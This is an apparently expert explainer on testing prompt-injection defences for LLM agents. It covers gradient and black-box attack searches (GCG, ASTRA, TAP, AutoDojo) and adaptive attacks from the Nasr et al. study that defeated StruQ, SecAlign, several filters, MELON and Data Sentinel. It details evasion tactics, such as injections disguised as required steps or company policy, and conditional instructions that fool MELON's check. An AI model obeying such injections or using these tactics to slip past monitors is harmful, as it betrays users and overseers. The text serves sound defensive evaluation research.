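The comparison with plain injections doesn't show how much of the increase came from fitting the attacks to the defences, because GCG also strengthens attacks in general. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues separated these effects by also testing texts they had optimised against the undefended agent.

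| Defence | Agent | ASR, optimised without the defence | ASR, fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

A tester who had the weights but ignored the defence would have concluded that paraphrasing nearly solved the problem on the Llama agent. Some of the difference may be because the fitted attacks against these two defences ran for more steps, and the two-stage attack also used more tokens. But when the researchers tried the texts made for each defence against all the others, in most cases a text worked best on the defence it was made for, and the advantage was large for the strongest defences.

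Since the defended and undefended agents faced different attacks, the results don't show that the defences were useless. A small follow-up on AgentDojo allows a fairer comparison because it included GCG against the Llama agent with no defence. That attack succeeded in 9 of 16 cases. Fitted attacks succeeded in 7 when the prompt contained a warning, and in 5 when a language model screened the tool results. The defences may have stopped a few attacks, but 16 cases are too few to be sure.

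In the follow-up, the attacks were weaker in a more realistic setting, AgentDojo. With a defence in place, they succeeded in 44% and 31% of cases, compared with more than half on InjecAgent. Zhan and colleagues think this is mainly because the AgentDojo conversations were longer. They averaged 3,823 tokens, nearly four times as many as the InjecAgent ones, and often included several rounds of tool use, which makes the filler harder to optimise.

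### What the fitted texts did not control

Each text was optimised only for the agent's next output, which was enough when the attack needed a single action. Averaged over the defences, the fitted attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded in 90% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 87% on the Llama agent. Attacks that steal data need two actions, and they succeeded less often. The Vicuna agent fetched the private information in 90% of cases but sent it off in only 75% of those, so the whole attack succeeded in 68% of cases. On the Llama agent, it succeeded in 57%.

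A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Against adversarial fine-tuning, many of the Vicuna agent's outputs began with the target, yet the attack success rate was lower than for the other GCG attacks, mostly because the agent failed to send the stolen data. With AutoDAN, outputs matched the target least often, but many began with a slightly different sentence that meant the same thing, and the attacks still worked.

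Invalid outputs also affected some of the scores, because they count as failed attacks. Repeating the user's request scored best of the prompt defences on the Vicuna agent, partly because it led to more invalid outputs. It still scored best when the researchers counted only valid outputs. They did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks, so the experiment can't show which defence is worth using.

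Zhan and colleagues also optimised each attack text for one case, with full knowledge of the prompt, the user's wording and the defence, though the attacker couldn't control the user's request. Real attackers may not have this access. Ma and colleagues point out that gradient attacks need the model's weights, which developers of proprietary agents don't release. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence separately, whereas a developer could combine several.

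### Newer models and stronger searches

Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B are small models, far less capable than those that run agents in 2026. Later studies have repeated parts of the experiment on newer models.

The closest study is *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which ran GCG on 80 AgentDojo cases without any defences. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23% of attempts when the researchers optimised a text for each case. TAP, a black-box method in which GPT-5 wrote and revised the injections, succeeded in 45%. TAP also took less time, about 0.6 hours per run compared with 1.5 for GCG.

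The study then replaced GCG's gradient shortlist with random tokens and kept the rest of the search the same. On two of AgentDojo's four settings, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the normal one in about 25%. The gradients, which only an attacker with the weights can compute, therefore did not raise the success rate in this test. The random version still needs the model's probabilities for the target, because it chooses between candidates by their exact loss.

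GCG's results also depend on choices unrelated to the defence. With 30 filler tokens in AgentDojo's office workspace, it succeeded in about 14% of attempts when the tokens were split between the start and end of the instruction, 8% when they all came before it and 3% when they all came after. The optimised tokens can also change when the attacker saves them as text, because the agent's software may split that text into different tokens. The researchers therefore rejected any candidate whose tokens changed in this way.

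*PIArena* (2026) tested GCG against several newer defences, although on summarising news articles rather than on agents. GCG succeeded in 63% of cases with no defence, 86% with the trained defence SecAlign++, 4% with DataFilter and 2% with PIGuard. *PIArena* describes GCG as using gradients from the model under attack, and mentions no added objective for evading the filters. The results for DataFilter and PIGuard may therefore resemble the success rate of unfitted texts against the perplexity filter, a rate that more than doubled once Zhan and colleagues fitted the attack.

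GCG is no longer the strongest search of its kind. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 methods derived from it and describes how AI agents designed new ones. The agents read the code and results of earlier methods, wrote a variant, tested it with a fixed amount of compute and tried again. They developed their methods on unrelated models, where the task was to force the model to output random strings of tokens. The best of these methods succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. The best earlier method succeeded in 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings.

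The attacker's goal in that test was only to make the model print "Hacked", so we can learn little from it about harmful actions by an agent. But it shows that a defence can look stronger than it is if testers use an older search. GCG had already done poorly against the original SecAlign, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) got better results on defences of this kind by first optimising where the model's attention falls.

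Some newer defence papers include fitted attacks. The GCG attack in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) targets the model's reasoning, which the defence examines, as well as the tool call. *SIEVE* (2025) gave a language model the defence's scoring rules, its threshold and a record of how it had handled the original attack. The model then rewrote each injection once, which raised the ASR from 5.9% to 7.5%. This attacker knew the defence's rules as well as a white-box tester would, but it had only one try at each injection and could not learn from the result.

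*AttriGuard* (2026) allowed its attacker many more tries, with a black-box search of 200 queries per case against agents running Gemini and Llama models. Several earlier defences did much worse against this search than against fixed attacks, but AttriGuard's own ASR was 7% on Gemini and 10% on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 queries on Gemini improved the attacks on the other defences but not on AttriGuard.

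## How can testers tell a strong defence from a weak attack?

An attack can fail because the defence works, or because the search missed a text that would have succeeded. The tester sees the same low attack success rate either way. Even a tester who has the model's weights can miss such a text, because a search that follows gradients can get stuck. Researchers who tested image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier, and many of the available checks for testing agents come from their work.

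### Misleading gradients in image classifiers

To fool an image classifier, an attacker makes small changes to the pixels until the classifier gives the wrong label. In a white-box attack, the gradient shows which changes bring the wrong label closer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist such attacks. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the gradient no longer led to them. This happened in three ways:

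- **Shattered gradients.** Part of the defence has no usable gradient. If it rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, for example, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. A slightly larger change can still flip the label.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence alters the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence puts the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

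The researchers found a remedy for each problem. For a defence with a rounding step, they ran the whole defence to get its output, but computed the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. For a random defence, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, in line with what its developers had claimed.

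Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is searching badly. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a worse result means the attacker has used the extra access poorly. Another sign is that random sampling finds images that fool the classifier when the gradient search finds none. The attack is also suspect if allowing larger changes to the pixels doesn't raise its success rate, or if it still fails on some images when there is no limit on its changes, since it could then replace the whole picture.

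Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defences they took on, even though almost all had gone through adaptive tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

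Two of the faults they found also matter for agents. Some developers had optimised a loss that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have reached the lowest loss without fooling the classifier. Others had relied on gradients where a different search would have worked better. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can then make the output jump, which makes the gradient unreliable. On some defences with losses that jump like this, black-box searches did better than gradient-based ones.

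### How StruQ and SecAlign train a model

Researchers faced a similar puzzle with the language-model defences StruQ and SecAlign. Both train a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data, but they use different loss functions.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) builds each training example from two examples in an existing dataset. It takes a request and its data from the first, such as a request for a Python function and a description of what the function should do. It then adds the request from the second, such as an unrelated question about dinosaurs, to that data. The function is the desirable answer, and a reply about dinosaurs is the undesirable one. Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write or label anything.

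Let $x$ be the prompt with the injection, $y_w$ the desirable answer and $y_l$ the undesirable one. StruQ, the earlier defence, trains the model to make the desirable answer more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

This loss contains nothing about $y_l$. A language model can produce an enormous number of different answers, so making one more probable may do little to suppress another. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, using a method called direct preference optimisation:

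$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in these experiments), and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the desirable answer becomes more probable than it was before training or the undesirable one becomes less probable. In tests on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the undesirable answer to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

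Neither defence trains on optimised attacks, because GCG is too slow to produce enough of them for training. Chen and colleagues trained on simple handmade injections and kept the optimised attacks for the test.

### How GCG's failure came to look like robustness

The test used 208 prompts, each with an injected request to print "Hacked". Chen and colleagues tried three optimised attacks, including GCG, and reported the highest success rate among them.

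| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Chen and colleagues also plotted GCG's loss at each step on Llama-3-8B. The loss quickly fell almost to zero both without a defence and with StruQ. With SecAlign, it levelled off above where the StruQ runs had started. They took this as a sign of "enhanced robustness".

The loss can level off high because no short text would make the model obey, or because such texts exist and GCG can't find them. The attacks had worked well on the undefended models, which rules out a broken implementation. But a search that works on an undefended model can still get stuck on a defended one.

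### Do GCG's gradients help?

*May I have your Attention?* directly tests GCG's search by comparing it with a version that draws its candidates from random token swaps instead of the ones the gradient ranks highest. Both versions started from the same random text and evaluated 512 candidates at each of 500 steps. The researchers ran this comparison on 50 prompts, with up to five starting texts for each.

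On average, the two versions reached almost the same lowest loss. With a single start, the difference between them varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 8.4. For comparison, a target with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. Averaging over more starts cut the standard deviation to 2.5. So when the gradient version clearly won on a prompt, it was mostly because of a lucky starting text.

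With the image defences, gradients had worked until the defence interfered with them, but the loss that GCG minimises seems to be hard to search with gradients even without a defence. *May I have your Attention?* therefore introduces an attack called ASTRA, which begins with a different loss.

### ASTRA's attention loss

If the attacker's instruction were the only text in the prompt, the model would follow it. ASTRA searches for filler tokens that bring the model closer to that situation by making it attend to the injected instruction and ignore everything else.

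Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A typical model has more than a thousand attention heads. Each head gives every token so far a weight, and its weights add up to 1. Let $J$ be the positions of the injected instruction's tokens, and $a_h(j)$ the weight that head $h$ gives to the token at position $j$. For one token of the target, the attention loss is

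$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \sum_h w_h \Big(1 - \sum_{j \in J} a_h(j)\Big)$$

If a head puts 10% of its attention on the injected instruction, the term in brackets is 0.9. At 60% it is 0.4, and at 100% it is 0. For longer targets, the attack adds up the losses for every token in the target.

The attack weights each head by $w_h$, which measures how strongly a small change in that head's attention affects the probability of the target. Most heads have little effect, so the attack ignores the least sensitive 75%. This weighting worked better than weighting all heads equally or using only the first or last layer.

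The attack has two phases:

1. For the first 350 steps, it runs GCG's search with the attention loss in place of the usual one. It keeps the text that makes the target most probable.
2. For the remaining 150 steps, it starts from that text and runs ordinary GCG.

The second phase therefore uses the same search that had stalled against SecAlign, but from a better starting point.

### What a few more tokens did to SecAlign

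The researchers attacked 40 of the prompts from SecAlign's own test. They ran GCG and ASTRA with the same starting texts, number of steps and number of candidates, and varied how many filler tokens the attacker could add. The table shows the share of prompts on which each attack succeeded against models trained with SecAlign.

| Filler tokens (before + after the instruction) | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: ASTRA | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: ASTRA |
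|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0 + 20) | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 (5 + 20) | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 (10 + 20) | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 (15 + 20) | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

On Llama-3, 15 extra tokens more than tripled the success rate of both attacks. A test that stopped at 20 tokens would have made SecAlign look much stronger than one that allowed 35, even though a planted email could easily hold 35. Limits on image attacks have a natural justification, because large changes become visible. Text has no obvious equivalent, and agents often read long documents.

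With 40 prompts, the percentages are uncertain. ASTRA's 57.5% success rate on Llama-3 is 23 successes in 40, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 42% to 72%. At 20 tokens on Llama-3, GCG succeeded on 5 prompts and ASTRA on 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The increase with budget is much clearer, with GCG rising from 5 prompts to 18 and ASTRA from 8 to 29.

The position of the tokens changed along with their number. With 20 tokens, all the filler came after the injected instruction, while every larger budget also put some before it. The first five tokens in front took ASTRA from 8 prompts to 23 on Llama-3, and the next five added only one more, so position may explain much of the jump. In the AgentDojo experiments that compared layouts, GCG also did far better with filler on both sides.

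For StruQ, the researchers report results for only one budget, 20 tokens after the instruction. GCG alone broke 28 of the 40 prompts on Mistral and 23 on Llama-3. The researchers then ran ASTRA on only the surviving prompts, and it broke 10 of 12 on Mistral and 8 of 17 on Llama-3, bringing the totals to 38 and 31. With the same budget, GCG alone broke only 13 and 5 prompts on the SecAlign versions of Mistral and Llama-3, so SecAlign does seem to make attacks harder than StruQ does.

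The GCG results also conflict with those of Chen and colleagues. On the SecAlign version of Mistral, none of their three attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time, whereas GCG with 20 tokens succeeded 32.5% of the time in *May I have your Attention?* The defence, the injected request and the type of attack were nominally the same. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but it recommends random starting texts instead of a fixed one, and its results show how much the starting text can matter. The choice of prompts could also have contributed. The researchers drew 50 at random and then dropped 10 that their hardware couldn't handle. ASTRA's memory use grows quickly with prompt length, so the dropped prompts may have been the longest.

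ASTRA's advantage over GCG also comes partly from more computing, because it takes about twice as long for the same number of evaluations. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the entire prompt and wants a fixed output. An attacker who wants an agent to leak private data can't write that output in advance, because it depends on the data. The experiment still shows that SecAlign's near-zero scores came largely from the limits of the attacks used to test it. Nasr and colleagues later reached a similar result with other attacks on its successor, Meta-SecAlign.

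### Why an attacker with more access can do worse

GCG can also do worse than an attack that has no access to the weights. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the black-box method TAP succeeded about twice as often as GCG on undefended agents, even though GCG evaluated about 205,000 candidates (256 at each of 800 steps) and TAP's settings allowed only about a hundred.

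TAP made better use of each attempt than GCG, partly because it could change more of the injection. GCG kept the attacker's request fixed and changed only the 30 tokens around it, whereas in TAP, GPT-5 could rewrite the whole injection, for instance to make it look like a system alert or a step the agent had to complete first. TAP also gave GPT-5 richer feedback after each attempt: the agent's reply, its tool calls and a score from 1 to 10. GPT-5 could therefore build on partial progress, while GCG used only the probability of one particular sentence. The study attributes the gap to GCG's unstable optimisation and to a loss that local gradients approximate poorly, which fits the comparison with random swaps.

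The result depends on the model that writes the attacks. In a search for a single injection that would work across many tasks, TAP succeeded in 45% of attempts with GPT-5 as the attacker, but only 11% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. GCG, a white-box attack, succeeded in 24%, so a tester with only GPT-5-mini would have concluded that GCG was stronger than TAP.

In the image work, a black-box attack that beat a white-box one suggested that the defence was hiding its gradients. These agents had no defence, so that can't be the explanation here. Testers who see the same pattern on a defended agent should therefore repeat the comparison without the defence. If the black-box attack wins by a similar margin both times, the problem is probably the white-box algorithm. If it wins only when the defence is on, the defence may be interfering with the gradients.

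Access to the weights can still help despite this result, because a white-box tester can run TAP and add information that TAP lacks. The best estimate of what a white-box attacker could do is the highest success rate from any method, whether or not it uses gradients.

### When a black-box search barely improves

Black-box searches can be weak as well. *AutoDojo* compares its attack with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of runs on the target agent. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the best earlier attack succeeded in 23.1% of cases, while AgentDojo's fixed text had reached 58.6%. A low score from these earlier attacks would therefore be weak evidence that a defence works. Against the filter DataFilter, the best of them reached only 5.7%, while AutoDojo reached 33.4%. A developer who had tested DataFilter with only the earlier attacks would have underestimated the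 success rate an attacker could reach by a factor of about six.

AutoDojo has also had a disappointing result. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence that turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. The researchers tried AutoDojo on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, and saw "limited improvement" over the benchmark's original attacks. They left the experiment out of their adaptive tests because AutoDojo added little pressure, and said the finding applied only to that combination of attack and model.

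In the same paper, AutoDojo worked well on a benchmark called ASB, where the attacker tries to get the agent to use an extra, malicious tool. The researchers adapted AutoDojo to this task, with GPT-5.4 writing one new injection per round for up to four rounds. Over 400 cases, the ASR on the undefended agent rose from 41% to 86%. It also rose from 13% to 30% for the defence MELON and from 11% to 26% for CaMeL, but stayed at 0% for APEX.

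The two results for APEX therefore deserve different weight. On ASB, the adaptive attack more than doubled its success against the undefended agent, so its failure against APEX is evidence that the defence works, at least against a four-round search. On AgentDojo, attacks also had a 0% success rate against APEX, but these were all fixed attacks. The researchers' adaptive attack there was weak, and they were right not to count it as a test APEX had passed. Its weakness still doesn't prove that AgentDojo agents running this model are hard to break. The researchers give no figures or number of rounds for the failed attempt, and *MetaPI* reports adaptive attacks that got past several defences on the same model.

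The adapted search may also have been weaker because it ranked candidate injections first by whether the agent completed the user's task, and then by whether the attack succeeded. An injection that hijacked the agent but spoiled the user's task would rank below a harmless one that let the agent finish the task. This ranking suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but a tester who wants the highest possible ASR should rank by attack success first.

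### Checks before trusting a low score

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected checks that would have exposed flawed tests of image classifiers. They warn against treating the list as proof of robustness, since a useless defence could pass every check. Several of the checks need only small changes to apply to agents.

**Testers should first attack the undefended agent.** If the attack rarely works there, its failure against the defence is weak evidence that the defence works. AgentDojo adds a control that gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent still can't carry it out, the case tests the agent's competence and should not count as a successful defence. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on a defence that others have already broken, or on one with a deliberate flaw. For an agent,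 that could be a filter that ignores everything after the first paragraph. An attack that fails against such a flaw is unlikely to succeed against a subtler one.

**Testers can compare the attack with random search**, giving both the same starting texts and the same number of evaluations. If random token swaps do as well as GCG, the gradients aren't helping, and the tester should change the loss or the method. If random search fails, that is only weak evidence that the defence is safe. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

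Testers should compare attacks case by case and count a case as broken if any attack breaks it, because a weaker attack can succeed where a stronger one fails. On StruQ's version of Mistral, GCG alone breaks 28 prompts, while counting both attacks brings the total to 38.

Testers should run each attack several times, from different starting texts. In the AgentDojo comparison of gradients with random swaps, about a quarter of ordinary GCG's attempts succeeded, but on about half of the tasks, at least one of four independent runs succeeded. With random swaps, at least one of four runs succeeded on about two thirds of the tasks. One run per task would have missed many attacks that a patient attacker could find. The starting texts should vary because four runs from the same text may all get stuck in the same place.

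**Testers can raise the attack's budget until its success rate stops rising.** Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. For planted text, the number of tokens needs a separate test. *May I have your Attention?* proposes that developers report results over a range of budgets, and argues that attack success against a strong defence should rise only slightly even when the budget grows a lot. Each test should change only one thing, so the filler should stay in the same positions as it gets longer. GCG was still improving against SecAlign at 35 tokens, so its 45% success rate on Llama-3 is not an estimate of the most it could achieve.

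A curve that levels off doesn't prove the defence is strong either. The search may have reached its own limit, as AutoDojo did on PIGuard, where doubling its rounds gained only three points. A different kind of attack might still do better.

**Look at the loss curves for individual cases.** An average can hide a few cases where the attack nearly worked. The shape of each curve also suggests what to try next:

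- If the loss is still falling at the last step, the search needs more steps.
- If it falls almost to zero but the agent doesn't carry out the attack, the target is a poor stand-in for success. The tester needs a new target, such as one that covers the second action in an attack that steals data.
- If it levels off at a high value, the defence may be strong or the search may be stuck. The tester should try new starting texts, then a different loss, and then a method that doesn't use gradients. SecAlign's curve looked like this, and 350 steps on the attention loss were enough to get GCG moving again.

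## What happened when well-resourced attackers took on twelve published defences?

Testers can avoid mistaking a weak attack for a strong defence by putting much more effort into attacking and trying several kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues did this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The fourteen authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also helped break the thirteen image defences in 2020.

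Ten of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. The attackers tested eight of the ten on AgentDojo agents. They tested the other two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, on single prompts without tools, so those results are weaker evidence about agents.

### One loop and four kinds of attacker

All the attacks follow the same loop:

1. **Propose** one or more attack texts.
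2. **Score** each text by trying it on the defended system.
3. **Select** the most promising texts.
4. **Update** the method or the pool of texts, and propose again.

The attacks differ in how they generate candidate prompts. The gradient-based attack, GCG, proposes token swaps. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence and describe gradient-based methods as brittle.

In the **reinforcement learning** version, a language model wrote the attacks. The researchers used a closed-source model with no safety training and gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defence. In each of five rounds per session, the model tried a text, received the response and a score, and revised the text. The researchers ran 32 sessions per case, then adjusted the model's weights to favour what had worked in the better sessions.

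In the **search** version, the attacking model's weights stayed fixed and only its record of past attempts grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new texts per round, up to 800 per case. It worked from a sample of earlier texts, the agent's responses to them, and ratings from 1 to 10 by another language model. The program stored the best texts in a grid sorted by length and diversity, which kept it from filling with near-copies of one idea. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler version and doubt that the exact design matters much.

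The fourth kind of attacker was **people**, who competed for prizes.

The search attack's ASR is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 texts worked. A fixed text gets only one try per case, so some of the difference between the two ASRs comes from the extra attempts. The search used 80 AgentDojo cases from the office workspace, Slack and travel settings. Nasr and colleagues left out the banking setting because they considered it less realistic.

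### Defences that reword the prompt

Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks had success rates as low as about 1% against these defences. The search attack succeeded 95% of the time or more on three of the four models tested. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

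The low starting figures also depended on the model. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attack text on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack already succeeded in 28% of cases against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching.

Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a step needed to complete the user's request, such as a message that had to be sent before a list of participants would be available. Repeating the user's request does little against these texts, because the agent treats the attacker's action as part of that request. Markers show where the text came from, but the model still has to determine whether the step is necessary.

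The third defence of this kind, RPO, adds an optimised passage to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. It was the only defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked with gradients, and they also used reinforcement learning against it.

### Defences that retrain the model

Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B that its developers trained with SecAlign's method to ignore injected instructions. They reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%, compared with 100% on the original Llama model. The training did raise the median number of attempts before the first success, from 14 to 37.

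The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Most of the successful attacks on these trained defences imitated instructions from the system.

Nasr and colleagues blame the training data, because the developers had trained on fixed or weak attacks. Earlier work on images had shown that this kind of training doesn't protect against stronger attacks. Image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training.

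The StruQ experiment also showed how an automated attack can produce misleading scores. When the attacking model could choose both the attack text and the words the target was supposed to output, it learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue such repetition, so the score rose, but the rise was not evidence about how well StruQ resists attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend using scores that stay close to real success, and reading the attacks as well as counting them.

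### Filters

The four filters were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small trained classifiers, and Model Armor's design is secret. The search received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. On an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and at least 90% against each of the other filters.

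The successful texts, like the altered bill that got past PIGuard in AutoDojo's tests, often contained no open attempt to override the user. One read like a company policy on how to record calendar changes, and a filter strict enough to flag it would also block many real company policies. The attacks still got through when Nasr and colleagues combined several filters.

### Defences that depend on a secret

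Data Sentinel and MELON try to detect an injection with a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

**Data Sentinel** gives a separate detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the untrusted data that follows. If the detector fails to repeat the key, something in the data must have interfered, so the defence flags the data. The developers trained the detector against adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none, even when the attacks were generated with GCG.

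To get past the detector, an attack has to redirect the main model while still letting the detector repeat the key. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their attacking model a combined score, which rose when the detector became more likely to repeat the key and when the main model became more likely to give the attacker's answer. In the test, the user wanted a text classified by sentiment and the attacker wanted it checked for spam, or the reverse. The main model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. In one successful attack, the attack text described sentiment as a clue to whether a message was spam. The output was still a short label, so its form looked normal.

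The attack's early texts all failed and scored poorly. Midway through training, a few partly worked, and the attack then improved quickly. A tester who had stopped before that point would have concluded that Data Sentinel was robust.

**MELON** runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the tool results from the first run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user, so MELON flags an injection.

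An attack can avoid this by triggering the harmful call only in the first run. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search found such texts by chance in 76% of cases, without any information about MELON. When the attacking model received the paper and the implementation, it soon started writing conditional instructions, which told the agent to make the harmful call during the real task but only summarise if asked for a summary. This raised the ASR from 76% to 95%.

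### What the attackers could see

Later papers often describe the study as white-box. Ma and colleagues introduce it as work with "a white-box attacker", although their appendix also lists its search and reinforcement-learning attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, attributes the results to attackers with access to the model's gradients or the defence's decision boundary. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues report for each defence mostly used less access than that.

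| Defence | Attacks | What the automated attack used | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search, people | The agent's responses and tool calls | No |
| RPO | Reinforcement learning, gradients | Token probabilities, a harm classifier's score and, for GCG, the weights | For GCG only |
| Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities and a harm classifier's score | No |
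| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities | No |
| Meta-SecAlign | Search, people | The agent's responses and tool calls | No |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Search, people | The same, plus the filter's verdict and confidence score | No |
| Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities from the main model and the detector | No |
| MELON | Search, people | The agent's responses and tool calls and, in the stronger version, the defence's paper and code | No |

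The attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack. A provider can hide token probabilities and a filter's confidence scores, and an outsider may not get 800 tries or see every tool call. But the attack that succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign needed neither gradients nor a detector's score, so keeping the model's weights secret wouldn't have prevented it.

### What the defences still achieved

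Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these results because they chose an attack to suit each defence, and the benchmarks and measures of success differ. For example, the 100% for Circuit Breakers is the jailbreak success rate, while the 80% for Data Sentinel is accuracy on a classification task.

The AgentDojo tests do allow a rougher comparison of each defence with no defence. The table gives the ASR as a share of cases, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it was not under attack.

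| Defence | Fixed text, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Llama-3.3 70B | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 100% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
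| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 95% | 58% |

Only PIGuard substantially lowered the attack success rate on all three models, but it also almost halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its protection would last if its developers tuned it to block harmless text less often. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and gave much less protection.

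The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with any of these defences or with none, so it gave no sign that the search would succeed in 75% of cases on the undefended agent. The claim that most of the defences fell to attacks with ASRs above 90% also needs qualifying, because ASRs stayed below 90% for every agent running GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise them to that level. They suggest running several searches in parallel, because a single search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

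Small differences in the table mean little, because each search ran only once per case and results varied a lot between runs. For instance, Protect AI appears to make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but its score also excludes some cases in which the filter removed the information the attacker wanted to steal.

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted content, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. The study is therefore strong evidence about defences based on prompts, training and filters, but it doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

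### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired an ordinary AgentDojo task with an attacker's goal. Participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether they had succeeded. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest winning text in each challenge earned $200, so participants had a reason to keep working after their first success.

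The competition and the search attack overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a particular combination of task, defence and model. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, and up to several hundred people worked on each one. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. The search had only one run per scenario, so several independent runs might have closed some of the gap. The result shows that a large group of motivated people can find attacks that one automated search misses, but not that a typical human tester is better than the search.

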